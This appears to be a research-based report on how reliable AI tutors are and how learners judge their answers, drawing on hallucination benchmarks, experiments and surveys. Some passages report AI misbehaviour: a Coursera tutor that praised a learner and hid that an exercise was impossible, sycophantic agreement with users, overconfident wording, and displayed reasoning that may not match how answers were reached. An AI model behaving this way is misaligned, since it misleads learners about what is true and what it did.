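Artificial Analysis regularly publishes results for current models on its AA-Omniscience test, which covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and mathematics, and the humanities and social sciences. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the test keeps only questions that are hard for leading models, and models cannot search for the answers. A wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

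The best-known figure from the test is the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, it is:

**hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)**

The formula leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time and declined or answered in part the other half. It does not mean that half of its answers were wrong. An invented example with 100 questions shows the difference.

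| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong | 10 | 14 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 10 | 56 |
| Hallucination rate | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 14 ÷ 70 = 20% |
| Share of all questions answered wrongly | 10% | 14% |

Model B has the lower hallucination rate, but a learner who asked both models all 100 questions would get more wrong answers and far fewer right answers from Model B.

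Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, which counts right answers as plus one and wrong answers as minus one, is 67 out of 100, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the questions it did not get right, a share called the hallucination rate. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third lowest at 8%. A small model can keep its rate low by declining to answer most questions, so a low rate alone does not show that a model would be a knowledgeable tutor.

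The rates have changed quickly. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1 around that time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, so older and newer figures are not strictly comparable. But that change is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one in Google's models, from 88% to 4% within about a year.

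These rates are for hard questions answered without search, so they greatly overstate how often a chatbot will mislead someone who asks it to explain inflation. They are more relevant to a trainee paralegal who asks about an obscure rule. If the model guesses 92% of the time when it fails to answer correctly, the trainee would rarely see an "I don't know" and would have no sign that this question was different from the easy ones. With a model that guesses only 4% of the time, the trainee would usually see a refusal and could look elsewhere.

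### Three documented cases

Individual cases show what a bad answer looks like to the person who receives it and what happens after someone reports it, but they cannot show how common the problem is.

Khanmigo is an AI tutor from Khan Academy, a US education non-profit. Barshay tested it on a school algebra problem with negative exponents, and it marked her correct answer wrong. She typed the same answer three times before Khanmigo accepted it. She noticed the error only because she already knew the answer, and a pupil might have given up and changed it. It is unclear whether Khanmigo recalculated or accepted the answer only because she kept repeating it. If repetition was enough, it could have accepted a wrong answer in the same way.

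Another reporter, Matt Barnum, who covers education for the Wall Street Journal, found that Khanmigo sometimes struggled with basic maths. He discussed this on the paper's podcast in *What Happens When an AI Tutor Struggles With Basic Math* (2024). About 65,000 schoolchildren were in Khanmigo's pilot at the time.

Khan Academy described changes to how its tutor calculates and teaches in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*. In April 2024, Dan Meyer, a critic whose own company makes maths products, added a note to *Khanmigo Doesn't Love Kids* saying that Khan Academy had since changed how Khanmigo handles students' thinking. Sal Khan, the founder, later wrote in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the models were "far better at math now" than in 2022. He added that AI was still not good at producing material to match school standards on the spot and worked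 far better with content written by human experts.

In eLearning Industry's *An AI Tutor Kept Praising A Failed Experiment*, an adult learner describes taking a Microsoft course on AI engineering on Coursera, an online course platform. One exercise was to change a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how varied its replies are, and compare the results. Microsoft was retiring the model the course specified, and the replacement the learner chose had no temperature setting, so the exercise could not be done with it.

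The course then required a conversation with an AI tutor about the experiment. The learner explained that the exercise was impossible. The tutor praised the learner's honesty, asked what temperature was supposed to do, and asked whether the output had seemed consistent or creative. When the learner replied that there was nothing to compare it with, the tutor praised that answer too. It turned the failure into a lesson about experimental design and finished with "Good job," without ever saying that the exercise could not be done.

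The learner reported the problem to Coursera. Support staff replied that the content was Microsoft's responsibility and suggested the community forum. More than 9,500 people had enrolled in the course.

This is a single anecdote, and only the learner's side of it is public. The studies above might not count this kind of failure, because the tutor may not have stated anything false. But a less confident learner could have invented an observation to satisfy the tutor and finished the module believing that the experiment had worked.

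One question in the Munich mock exam asked students to interpret a figure of 0.3021 for the relationship between household income and holiday spending. The correct reading is that a household spends about 0.30 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. In its comments, GPT-4 marked down ten students who gave this answer and listed the correct figure as 30 cents. The answer was written as "30 cents" in the lecturers' solution, and the model apparently treated an amount in euros as a different answer. Most students would notice this mistake, though someone who was already unsure might not.

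Another question used a variable coded 1 for households with any children and 0 for those with none. In 30 comments, GPT-4 explained the result as if the variable were the number of children. The result compares households with and without children, but GPT-4's reading would make it the effect of each additional child. The explanation sounds reasonable and uses the right vocabulary.

Herklotz and colleagues found two errors when they later read through the platform's comments. Nobody in the study reported that students had caught them. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the comments as rather or very useful.

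## How learners judge whether an answer is right

Learners who already know a subject can check an AI tutor's answer against their own knowledge. Most people ask because they don't know, so they rely on cues such as how sure the answer sounds, how long it is or whether it names a source. A cue is useful only if right answers have it more often than wrong ones, which is not true of many of the cues that people notice most easily.

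### How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recruited 301 US adults online, aged 18 to 79. Participants read 40 questions, each with a language model's answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some read trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. Others read academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. The academic questions came from the same collection that Arvin used to test sycophancy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

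A model gives each possible answer a probability, which users don't normally see. The researchers compared these probabilities with people's estimates in two ways:

- *Calibration error* is the gap between confidence and accuracy. If someone is 90% sure of 50 answers and 30 of them (60%) are right, the gap for those answers is 30 percentage points. The researchers grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps, with more weight for larger groups.
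- *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If you pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the score is the chance that the person was more confident in the right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

People's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people thought the models were more accurate than they were. People also had much lower discrimination scores:

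| Questions and model | Model's own probabilities | People who read the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

An overconfident learner can reduce the calibration error by trusting every answer a little less, but that does nothing for discrimination.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% of questions right and the model got 52%, and with PaLM 2, they got 45% and the model got 47%. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so learners with some background might do better. Current models would get more of these questions right, but people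 wouldn't necessarily be better at spotting the remaining errors.

### A confident tone

In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write each explanation as if they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the probability the model had given its answer. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The model gave the correct answer, velocity, but opened with "I am sure" in one version and "I am not sure" in another. For all three models, people's confidence in the answers rose with each step up in stated certainty.

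People evidently use tone to judge whether an answer is right, but tone was no guide in this experiment because the researchers had chosen it. Tone is a better guide when the wording matches the model's own probability that the answer is right, but only the developer can control that. Post-training can make the wording more confident than that probability justifies, since people who rate answers often prefer confident ones.

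Fluent writing may also stop learners from checking an answer. When someone struggles through a textbook chapter, the difficulty is a sign that they haven't understood it. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), quick, fluent AI answers reduce these signs of difficulty, which encourages people, especially novices, to accept an answer without verifying it.

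Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates to judge answers to ten questions on digital logic, the design of circuits that process 0s and 1s. All the students were taking a course on the subject or had recently finished one. For each question, they compared answers from two of three models (GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku) and marked which one was correct and which one sounded confident, with the option to choose "both" or "none".

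None of the models matched the official solution to any of the first seven questions, yet students judged these wrong answers correct 68% of the time. They rated GPT as the most confident model. But their ratings of how confident the models sounded were also high on questions where they rejected the answers, so some students noticed the confident tone without being persuaded by it.

The 68% figure may be too harsh on the students. An AI model, Perplexity, compared the answers with the official solutions and gave no partial credit. On two of the seven questions, the models designed circuits that did the required job but broke a condition in the question. A student who accepted one of those designs had missed the condition but was not entirely wrong.

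### Length and visible reasoning

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long versions had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest versions, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. People were more confident in short explanations than in the briefest versions, and most confident in long ones. Yet their score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest versions, so the extra text made answers more convincing without helping people spot the wrong ones.

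Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning as well as the answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, using ten logic questions in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the US law school entrance exam. They recruited 559 US adults online, with an average age of 41, and gave each a chatbot that presented its answers in one of three ways. They chose the questions so that the chatbot would get exactly five right.

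| What the chatbot showed | Questions people got right | Questions people thought they got right | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.2 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Summary of reasoning, with the answer | 6.1 | 8.1 | 3.8 |
| Full reasoning, then the answer at the press of a button | 5.5 | 7.9 | 3.8 |

The summary made people trust the chatbot more but did not improve their scores. People who saw the full reasoning scored lower, although its length may not be the cause. That version used a smaller model because GPT-5, which ran the other two versions, does not reveal its full reasoning. The link between visible reasoning and overestimated scores was explained more by how pleasant people found the chatbot than by how much they trusted it.

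Fernandes and colleagues cite research showing that the reasoning a model displays can also differ from how it reached its answer. A learner who finds no fault in the steps has therefore checked an argument for the answer, but not necessarily the process that produced it.

Length was not a reliable guide to correctness in the digital logic study either. Students most often marked GPT and Gemini as wordy and found Claude more concise, but GPT and Claude each got two of the ten questions right and Gemini got three.

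### Fit with what the learner already knows

People are more likely to trust AI when its answers match their existing views, according to research cited in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025). This is often sensible. A payroll clerk who knows roughly what a month's deductions should be will notice a figure that is ten times too high.

A learner who knows only the standard case may accept a wrong answer about an unusual one. One digital logic question showed a circuit that counts in the order 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 before returning to 0. GPT and Claude described it as an ordinary counter that runs from 0 to 7, the kind textbooks teach first. A student who remembered the textbook version might have found this answer familiar and therefore convincing. Thota and colleagues did not ask students why they accepted particular answers, so this is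 only a possible explanation.

Sycophancy also weakens this cue. Suppose a learner has a hunch about which of four options is right, and the hunch has a 50% chance of being correct. They ask a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the learner doesn't mention their hunch and the chatbot picks the same option, the chance that the hunch is correct rises to 92%. If the learner mentions it first and the chatbot always agrees with its user, the chance stays at 50%, even though the reply may look identical.

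### Consistency between answers

A chatbot asked the same question more than once may answer in a different style or give different facts. *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning* (Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy, 2026) reports a study in which 31 engineering graduate students at Purdue University in the US answered verbal reasoning questions like those on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The students answered four questions alone and 16 with what they thought was a chatbot, though researchers were sending replies they had written in advance.

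The replies came in four styles, with four questions for each:

- *Standard* replies were short bullet points, with ticks and crosses to mark right and wrong options.
- *Lengthy* replies ran to four or five paragraphs.
- *Unstructured* replies listed information from the least relevant to the most relevant.
- *Ambiguous* replies were vague and gave no definite answer.

Most students noticed little inconsistency, with an average rating of about 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). Those who noticed more reported greater damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.62) and to their learning (0.50). But neither the inconsistency they noticed nor the damage to their trust was significantly related to how many questions they got right.

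The correlation with trust is partly built into the survey, since students who saw no inconsistency had little reason to report that it had damaged their trust. Some loss of trust was also reasonable, because a vague reply is worse when the question has a definite answer. But the replies did not differ in factual correctness, so students were mistaken if they took the changes in style as a sign of unreliable facts. Students rated the visual cues, ticks and crosses, an average of 4.6 out of 5 for helping them understand the answers.

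Factual consistency across answers is a better cue, which is why Pardos and Bhandari's majority vote worked so well in algebra. Pal and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing inconsistent answers lowered people's opinion of the AI but improved their understanding of the material.

Consistency within a single answer is much weaker evidence that it is right. Students in the digital logic study rated GPT as the most consistent model, and many wrong answers got high ratings for consistency. Several of the models' wrong tables of circuit behaviour contained no contradictions but described a different circuit from the one in the question.

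Many learners use chatbots to check facts even though they worry about misinformation. Terzimehić and colleagues surveyed 776 adults in Germany, with an average age of 32, in February 2025. Of these, 678 used chatbots for learning, and just over half of that group did so for work, which makes this one of the few large surveys to include many working adults. Learners named misinformation more often than any other problem (68%), but 301 of those concerned about it also used chatbots to verify information.

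The researchers suggest that these learners put convenience ahead of accuracy, but their behavior may be less contradictory than it looks. If the original claim came from a colleague or a website, a chatbot is a second source, though an imperfect one. If it came from a chatbot, the value of the check depends on whether the second answer could have been different. Half or more of the learners used only one chatbot for learning, and 93% used ChatGPT, so many second opinions probably came from the same model as the first and may have repeated its mistakes.

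### Cited sources

In interviews with Pal and colleagues, students said that citations would overcome their reluctance to trust an AI explanation over a human expert's. They were predicting the effect of citations, and they might still accept a wrong answer with a convincing reference.

People use similar cues to judge news on social media. Terzimehić and colleagues describe a study in which participants looked at the web address, the writing style and their own interest in the topic. A chatbot's answer often has no web address to judge, and its style is little help because a model writes true and false statements in much the same way.

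A citation alone is weak evidence that an answer is right, because the reference may be invented or may lead to a real document that does not support the answer. Suppose an apprentice electrician asks for the minimum depth of a buried cable and gets a figure with a link to the wiring regulations. The link makes the answer look more reliable, but it helps confirm the figure only if the apprentice opens it and finds the figure there.

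### AI and human labels

To test whether a label changes students' judgement, Pal and colleagues gave the eight students they interviewed pairs of explanations about basic electronics, one from a person and one from an AI. Each source supplied both right and wrong explanations. One right answer described a loop as a closed path around a circuit, and a wrong one described it as an open path. The wrong human answers drew on misconceptions that researchers had recorded among students.

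The students judged the explanations in three rounds:

1. They saw pairs with no labels.
2. They saw pairs with "AI" and "human" labels, which were accurate for some students and swapped for others.
3. Students who had seen accurate labels now saw swapped ones, and the other way round.

Each time, students chose the explanation they preferred and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Swapping the labels separates the effect of the label from that of the text. A student who prefers an AI-written passage marked "human" is responding at least partly to the label.

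The published findings describe what students said but give no figures for how often a label changed their choice. Students credited teaching assistants with experience, and one said that assistants "know where students struggle". They doubted AI because of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak maths. With only eight students, even exact counts would have been weak evidence about learners in general.

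Learners in this experiment could not tell from the label which explanation was right, because both sources produced right and wrong ones. The label is not dependable outside the experiment either, since "human" could mean a lecturer with time to think, a tired teaching assistant or a classmate who has misunderstood the lecture. Even teachers' replies were not always better than AI drafts in the programming course that Van Mullem and colleagues studied.

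The name of the AI model may also affect how learners judge its answers. Thota and colleagues let students see which models had written the answers and choose which two to compare. GPT received the most preference votes, although Gemini got one more question right. GPT's reputation or writing style may explain this, but students may also have included GPT in more of their comparisons.

### Overconfidence after AI help

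Learners who misjudge an AI tutor's answers may also misjudge the work they do using those answers. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 20 logic questions from the LSAT to 246 US adults, whose average age was 40. Participants had to ask ChatGPT about each question before answering it. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had got right and how many ChatGPT would have got right on its own. The comparison group was 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study.

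| | Average, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, in the earlier study | 9.5 |
| Participants with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone, over 100 attempts | 13.7 |
| Participants' estimate of ChatGPT's score alone | 17.7 |

ChatGPT probably helped, but participants overestimated their own scores by 3.5 questions. They also estimated ChatGPT's accuracy at about 89%, when it was 68%. Trusting ChatGPT too much may explain much of their overconfidence, since people who largely followed its answers and thought nearly all of them were right would expect a high score.

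Their confidence in individual answers was only a little more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

The researchers saw the same pattern in a second experiment with 452 people, which added its own comparison group without AI and extra pay for accurate estimates. According to Aalto University's article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most ChatGPT users rarely sent more than one prompt per question. That was the minimum the task required, and it left them little chance of discovering that an answer was wrong.

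Normally, people who do worst on such tests overestimate themselves most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the first experiment, the lowest scorers overestimated their results by 4.5 questions, compared with 1.7 for the highest scorers. But once Fernandes and colleagues accounted for a general upward bias and random error, they found no Dunning–Kruger effect among ChatGPT users, meaning that skill at the task no longer gave people the usual advantage in judging how well they had done.

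In the later experiment on visible reasoning, people again overestimated their scores, by 1.7 to 2.4 questions out of 10. Their estimates barely correlated with their actual scores (0.07 to 0.10). Every group used AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overconfidence came from the chatbot.

AI help does not always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and on average they guessed too low. Those who had worked without AI underestimated by 0.9 of a question, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.5, but the differences between the study's five groups could be due to chance. Studies that found overconfidence used different tasks, so AI may inflate people's confidence in some kinds of work and not others.

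### What learners know about AI's mistakes

In the LSAT experiment, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI were slightly worse at estimating their own scores (a correlation of 0.21 between claimed knowledge and error). However, the self-ratings in the questionnaire may be a poor measure of what people know.

*Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (Das, Thompson and Bego, 2026) surveyed 212 first-year engineering students at the University of Louisville in the US during their first week of classes in autumn 2025. The students answered 11 questions about generative AI, including how to treat the information it provides for an assignment, and rated their own knowledge and skills. They scored 58% on the test and gave themselves the equivalent of 64%, but their scores and self-ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

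Students with more experience of AI rated themselves higher than the others (68% against 60%) but scored lower on the test (55% against 60%). The gap in test scores is only about half a question. It may also reflect other differences between the groups, so it does not show that using AI made students less knowledgeable.

The test was not very reliable, as students who got one question right were not much more likely to get the others right. Poor reliability makes correlations look weaker than they are. But a standard correction for this raises the correlation only to about 0.11, so self-ratings would still be a very weak indicator of knowledge.

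The test covered general knowledge of AI, so a high score would not guarantee that a student could spot a wrong answer about thermodynamics. However, its questions came from a longer test that predicted students' performance on AI-assisted tasks better than their self-ratings did, according to earlier research cited by Das and colleagues.

Learners' beliefs about why AI makes mistakes may affect which answers they check. One student interviewed by Pal and colleagues said, "I know AI hallucinates and makes mistakes", but this general belief does not help a learner pick out a wrong answer. Other students thought AI was especially bad at maths. A student who believes this may redo every sum but accept every date and reference, even though a model without search is most likely to be guessing when it gives rarely mentioned facts.

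## Why people study with tools they do not trust

Many adults know that AI tutors make mistakes and study with them anyway, as the German survey of people who learn with chatbots showed. Other surveys show how common this is, and interviews help explain it. Most of the surveys cover "AI tools" in general, which include AI tutors but also writing aids and the AI summaries in search engines.

### Use, doubt and checking in six surveys

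King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) has the most direct figures on checking. In April 2026, the researchers polled 1,000 university students in Great Britain and 1,215 UK workers. Only the 899 students and 837 workers who used AI answered the questions about problems and checking.

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports answers from 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, runs the survey every year, so it also shows changes over time. A larger survey of nearly 12,000 undergraduates in 15 countries comes from Chegg, which sells textbooks and tutoring online. GovTech's news report *Survey* gives the main results for 2025.

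Two US surveys reach adults outside full-time degrees. Jobs for the Future, a non-profit that works on training and employment, had a polling firm question 3,020 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 for *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026). It counts everyone over 16 enrolled in education or training as a "learner", according to its *AI Usage in Education is Growing, But Gaps in Guidance Persist* (2026), so the group includes trainees, college students and some school pupils. *The Adult Learner Prompt Report* (Hyland, 2026) describes a February 2026 survey of 1,046 US workers, all of whom used AI in their jobs. Hyland runs American College of Education, the online college that commissioned the survey.

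The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne conducted it jointly with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* summarises what employees and students said, and Jersey Finance's *Global Study* gives the share of all respondents who were willing to trust AI.

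In the table, a dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Survey | Who answered | Use AI | Doubt it | Check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London, students | 1,000 British university students, April 2026 | 77% at least a few times a month | 85% of users have met a problem with its output | 43% of users usually or always, 19% rarely or never |
| King's College London, workers | 1,215 UK workers, April 2026 | 46% at least a few times a month | 65% of users have met a problem with its output | 44% of users usually or always, 25% rarely or never |
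| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates, December 2025 | 95% in at least one way | 35% say false results make them less likely to use it | – |
| GovTech, on Chegg's survey | Nearly 12,000 undergraduates in 15 countries, 2025 | 80% for their studies | Over half of users worry about wrong information | – |
| Jobs for the Future | US learners aged 16 and over, late 2025 | 70% at least weekly | 53% of infrequent users cite a lack of trust | – |
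| Hyland | 1,046 US workers who use AI, February 2026 | Everyone, by design | 65% worry that it is inaccurate or incomplete | – |
| Melbourne Business School | Employees in 47 countries, winter 2024–25 | 58% regularly | 46% of all respondents are willing to trust AI | 66% have used output without evaluating it |

The last column doesn't show that employees around the world are more careless than British workers, because the survey questions were different. The 66% is the share of employees worldwide who have used AI output without evaluating it, while the British figures describe what people normally do. Only 20% of the British workers said they always check, so the other 80% must sometimes skip the check. About 85% of British students must do so too.

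Students and workers were almost equally likely to check usually or always. However, 20% of workers always checked, compared with 15% of students, and 10% of workers never did, compared with 4% of students.

In the Jobs for the Future survey, distrust discouraged only a small share of learners from using AI. Of the 30% who did not use AI every week, 53% gave a lack of trust as a reason, or about 16% of all learners. If the pollsters asked only the 22% who rarely or never used AI, the share is about 12%.

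Hyland's survey also found workers using AI despite limited trust in it. When they needed to learn something, 23% asked AI first and 24% asked a colleague first, but only 7% trusted AI more than a colleague or manager. Even if everyone in that 7% went to AI first, at least two-thirds of those who did trusted it no more than a colleague or manager.

### What learners say

In *Learners Do Not Trust GenAI, but They Find It Useful Anyway*, Farhan and Eaton (2026) analysed interviews with 35 students who had completed a first-year writing course at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Twenty-four were wary of AI because its answers might be inaccurate, and 33 found it attractive because it was always available and could help with many tasks. At least 22 students, nearly two-thirds of the total, must therefore have held both views.

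The students complained of invented sources, shallow treatment of real ones and text too general for an essay. Many responded by using AI for smaller tasks, such as checking grammar, shortening a paragraph or clarifying one concept from a reading. Almost all (32 of 35) could explain when and why they would use it.

This is a sensible kind of distrust, but choosing a suitable task is different from judging the answer. Students said much more about choosing tasks than about judging answers, and Farhan and Eaton found no evidence that knowing about AI's limits changed how students dealt with those limits.

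One student compared AI with emailing an instructor and waiting for a reply. The student said instant feedback "is more reliable to me than going to a study group". "Reliable" here seems to mean that an answer will come, whether or not it is right. A learner who uses the word this way in a survey could rate an AI tutor as reliable and still expect it to make mistakes.

The interviews took place between August 2023 and January 2024, so some of the complaints may be out of date, though instant answers probably still appeal to students. Farhan and Eaton also suspect that some students did not fully disclose how much they used AI, because the university's rules were inconsistent and sometimes strict.

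For *Adult Education Students' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, Michel (2025) interviewed eight students in adult education, a field that includes English classes, career training and courses for people who left school without a diploma. Some had feared or distrusted AI at first and became more comfortable with it by using it. One came to rely on it for writing help because it "actually makes things easier".

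Michel's students described losing their fear of an unfamiliar tool, which is a different kind of trust from what the Toronto students lacked. People can lose that fear without any evidence that the tool's answers are right. Michel interviewed eight people, so the study can show that trust sometimes grows this way, but not how often.

Some students also worried about depending on AI. One wondered whether it was "making me lazy" and wanted to be sure they understood the work.

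### Usefulness matters more than trust

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), the full report from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, includes a statistical model of how often employees use AI. Each factor in the model has a number for how strongly it is linked to use when the other factors are held constant. Zero means no link, and a negative number means that more of the factor goes with less use.

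| Factor | Link with how often employees use AI | Link with how critically they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI and confidence in using it | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Benefits they have seen at work | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Trust in AI at work | 0.05 | −0.24 |

Trust had almost nothing to do with how often people used AI, but employees who trusted it more were less critical of its output. Distrust seems to make people more careful without making them stop using it.

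In a related model of whether the general public accepts the use of AI in society, expected benefits had a link of 0.22 with acceptance, and perceived risks had a link of only −0.05. The researchers suggest this helps explain why people use AI despite their concerns.

Both models use one survey taken at a single point in time, so they cannot show what causes what. Trust may make people less careful, or people who check carefully may find errors and lose trust. The employees also rated their own knowledge and care, and people who rate themselves highly on one may do the same on the other.

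### Speed and the cost of checking

When Stephenson and Armstrong asked undergraduates what made them more likely to use AI, 47% chose better work, 45% chose saving time and 38% chose instant support. Only 19% said they learned more with AI than without it. Most students therefore have a reason to use an AI tutor even if they don't believe it teaches well.

Checking an AI tutor's answers uses up some of the time the tutor saves. Suppose the tutor gets 5% of answers wrong and each answer takes four minutes to check. On average, the learner must check 20 answers, which takes 80 minutes, to find one mistake. Checking every answer is worthwhile only if a missed mistake would waste more than 80 minutes of the learner's time.

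A learner who has missed some of the tutor's errors will get this calculation wrong. The learner in the earlier example thought the tutor was 98.5% accurate when it was 95% accurate. At 98.5%, finding one mistake would take about 67 checks, or nearly four and a half hours. The learner would then have a good reason not to check, but it would be based on a false estimate.

The sum also leaves out anyone else who pays for the mistake, such as the people whose wages a payroll clerk miscalculates.

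People may plausibly skip checks to save time, and in Hyland's survey half the workers said that learning with AI felt more efficient than ordinary workplace training. But the surveys don't show that the people who value speed are the ones who skip checks. Speed may also be becoming less important to students, as the share of undergraduates who named saving time fell from 51% to 45% in a year. Over the same year, the share who used AI to help with assessed work rose from 89% to 94%.

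### Low stakes

People may not check because most errors do little harm. In a King's College London survey, 55% of students and 58% of workers said problems with AI output had caused no more than a minor inconvenience. They may use a tool they don't fully trust as they would a weather forecast, accepting that it is sometimes wrong.

For the other 45% of students and 39% of workers, the problem was moderate or serious, including 9% of students and 7% of workers who called it serious. In the Melbourne study, 56% of employees reported making mistakes in their work because of AI. Someone who learned a wrong rule and never found out would report no trouble, so these answers probably understate the harm errors do.

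Students also use AI for tasks where mistakes matter. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 61% of undergraduates had used AI to explain concepts when preparing assessed work, which was the most common use, and 12% had put AI text straight into work for assessment. A wrong explanation can affect everything a student builds on it, while a bad suggestion for an essay title does almost no harm. Low stakes may explain why people don't check a brainstorm, but they don't adequately explain why people don't check what AI tells them about a concept that is on the exam.

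### No one else to ask

Some learners turn to AI because nobody else is available. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 28% of undergraduates said that being able to get help outside normal study hours made them more likely to use it. One of Michel's students said AI helped "when I'm working at night or early in the morning".

At work, people often learn from AI because they have no trainer. Hyland reports that 63% of workers had learned skills from AI that their employer had never formally taught them. Workers may lack guidance as well as training, since 42% of those in the King's College London survey said their employer had not made clear whether to use AI.

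But many people who ask AI could ask someone else. The student who preferred AI to a study group had one available. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees had at least sometimes used AI instead of working with other people. Among the undergraduates Chegg surveyed, the share who turned to AI first when they were stuck rose from 10% in 2023 to 29% in 2025, compared with 15% who first asked other students. There is no reason to think this rise happened because classmates became harder to find.

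So "no one else" often means no one who will answer straight away. A person who can wait may still choose an instant answer that might be wrong over a better one the next day. A university that employs more tutors will help students who have nobody to ask, but it may do little for those who don't want to wait.

### Not wanting to admit ignorance

In Hyland's survey, 29% of workers had used AI to learn something without admitting that they didn't know it, which Hyland calls learning in secret. The figure was 32% for managers and 30% for healthcare workers.

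The word "secret" may be too strong, since a worker who reads a manual at home also learns without admitting ignorance but isn't being secretive. The answers show that AI lets people avoid asking, but not that they use it out of embarrassment. Hyland also found that 32% of millennials learn this way, compared with 28% of Gen Z and 26% of Gen X. The survey had only about 150 Gen Z workers, so differences this small could be due to chance.

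Students' own comments are better evidence of embarrassment. One of Michel's students described ChatGPT as "like having a tutor who does not judge me". Another liked being able to fix mistakes in private before handing work in. An undergraduate in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey valued asking questions "without judgement" and as often as necessary. Adults who return to education after doing badly at school may feel this embarrassment more than most.

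A nurse who asks a colleague about a dose reveals that they are unsure, but may get a correction along with the answer. Using an AI tutor to keep that uncertainty private leaves out the person most likely to notice a mistake.

### Learning to use AI for its own sake

Some people use AI partly to get better at using it. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 29% of undergraduates gave this as a reason, and 68% thought that being able to use generative AI effectively was essential to thrive in today's world. Half of the employees in the Melbourne study felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. One of Michel's students expected learning the tools now to help at work later.

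People can want to improve their AI skills without trusting the tools. A trainee accountant, for example, may think a chatbot is often wrong about tax and still want to know how to work with it. Having a job may strengthen this motive. Between 23% and 38% of undergraduates with jobs wanted to improve their AI skills, depending on the hours they worked, compared with 19% of those without jobs. Students without jobs were also the most likely to have no interest in AI tools, at 12%.

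### What counts as use, and what counts as doubt

Surveys of similar people can give very different figures because their questions differ. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 95% of UK undergraduates used AI, counting any use during the academic year for study, work or hobbies. Their examples of AI included Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. King's College London found that 77% of British students used AI for a job or course at least a few times a month. Only 8% of students in the second survey said they never used AI, so the two surveys nearly agree on how many students use it at all.

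Some people use AI without knowing it. One of Michel's students learned during the interview that the voice assistants they used every day were AI, so a survey would have missed that use.

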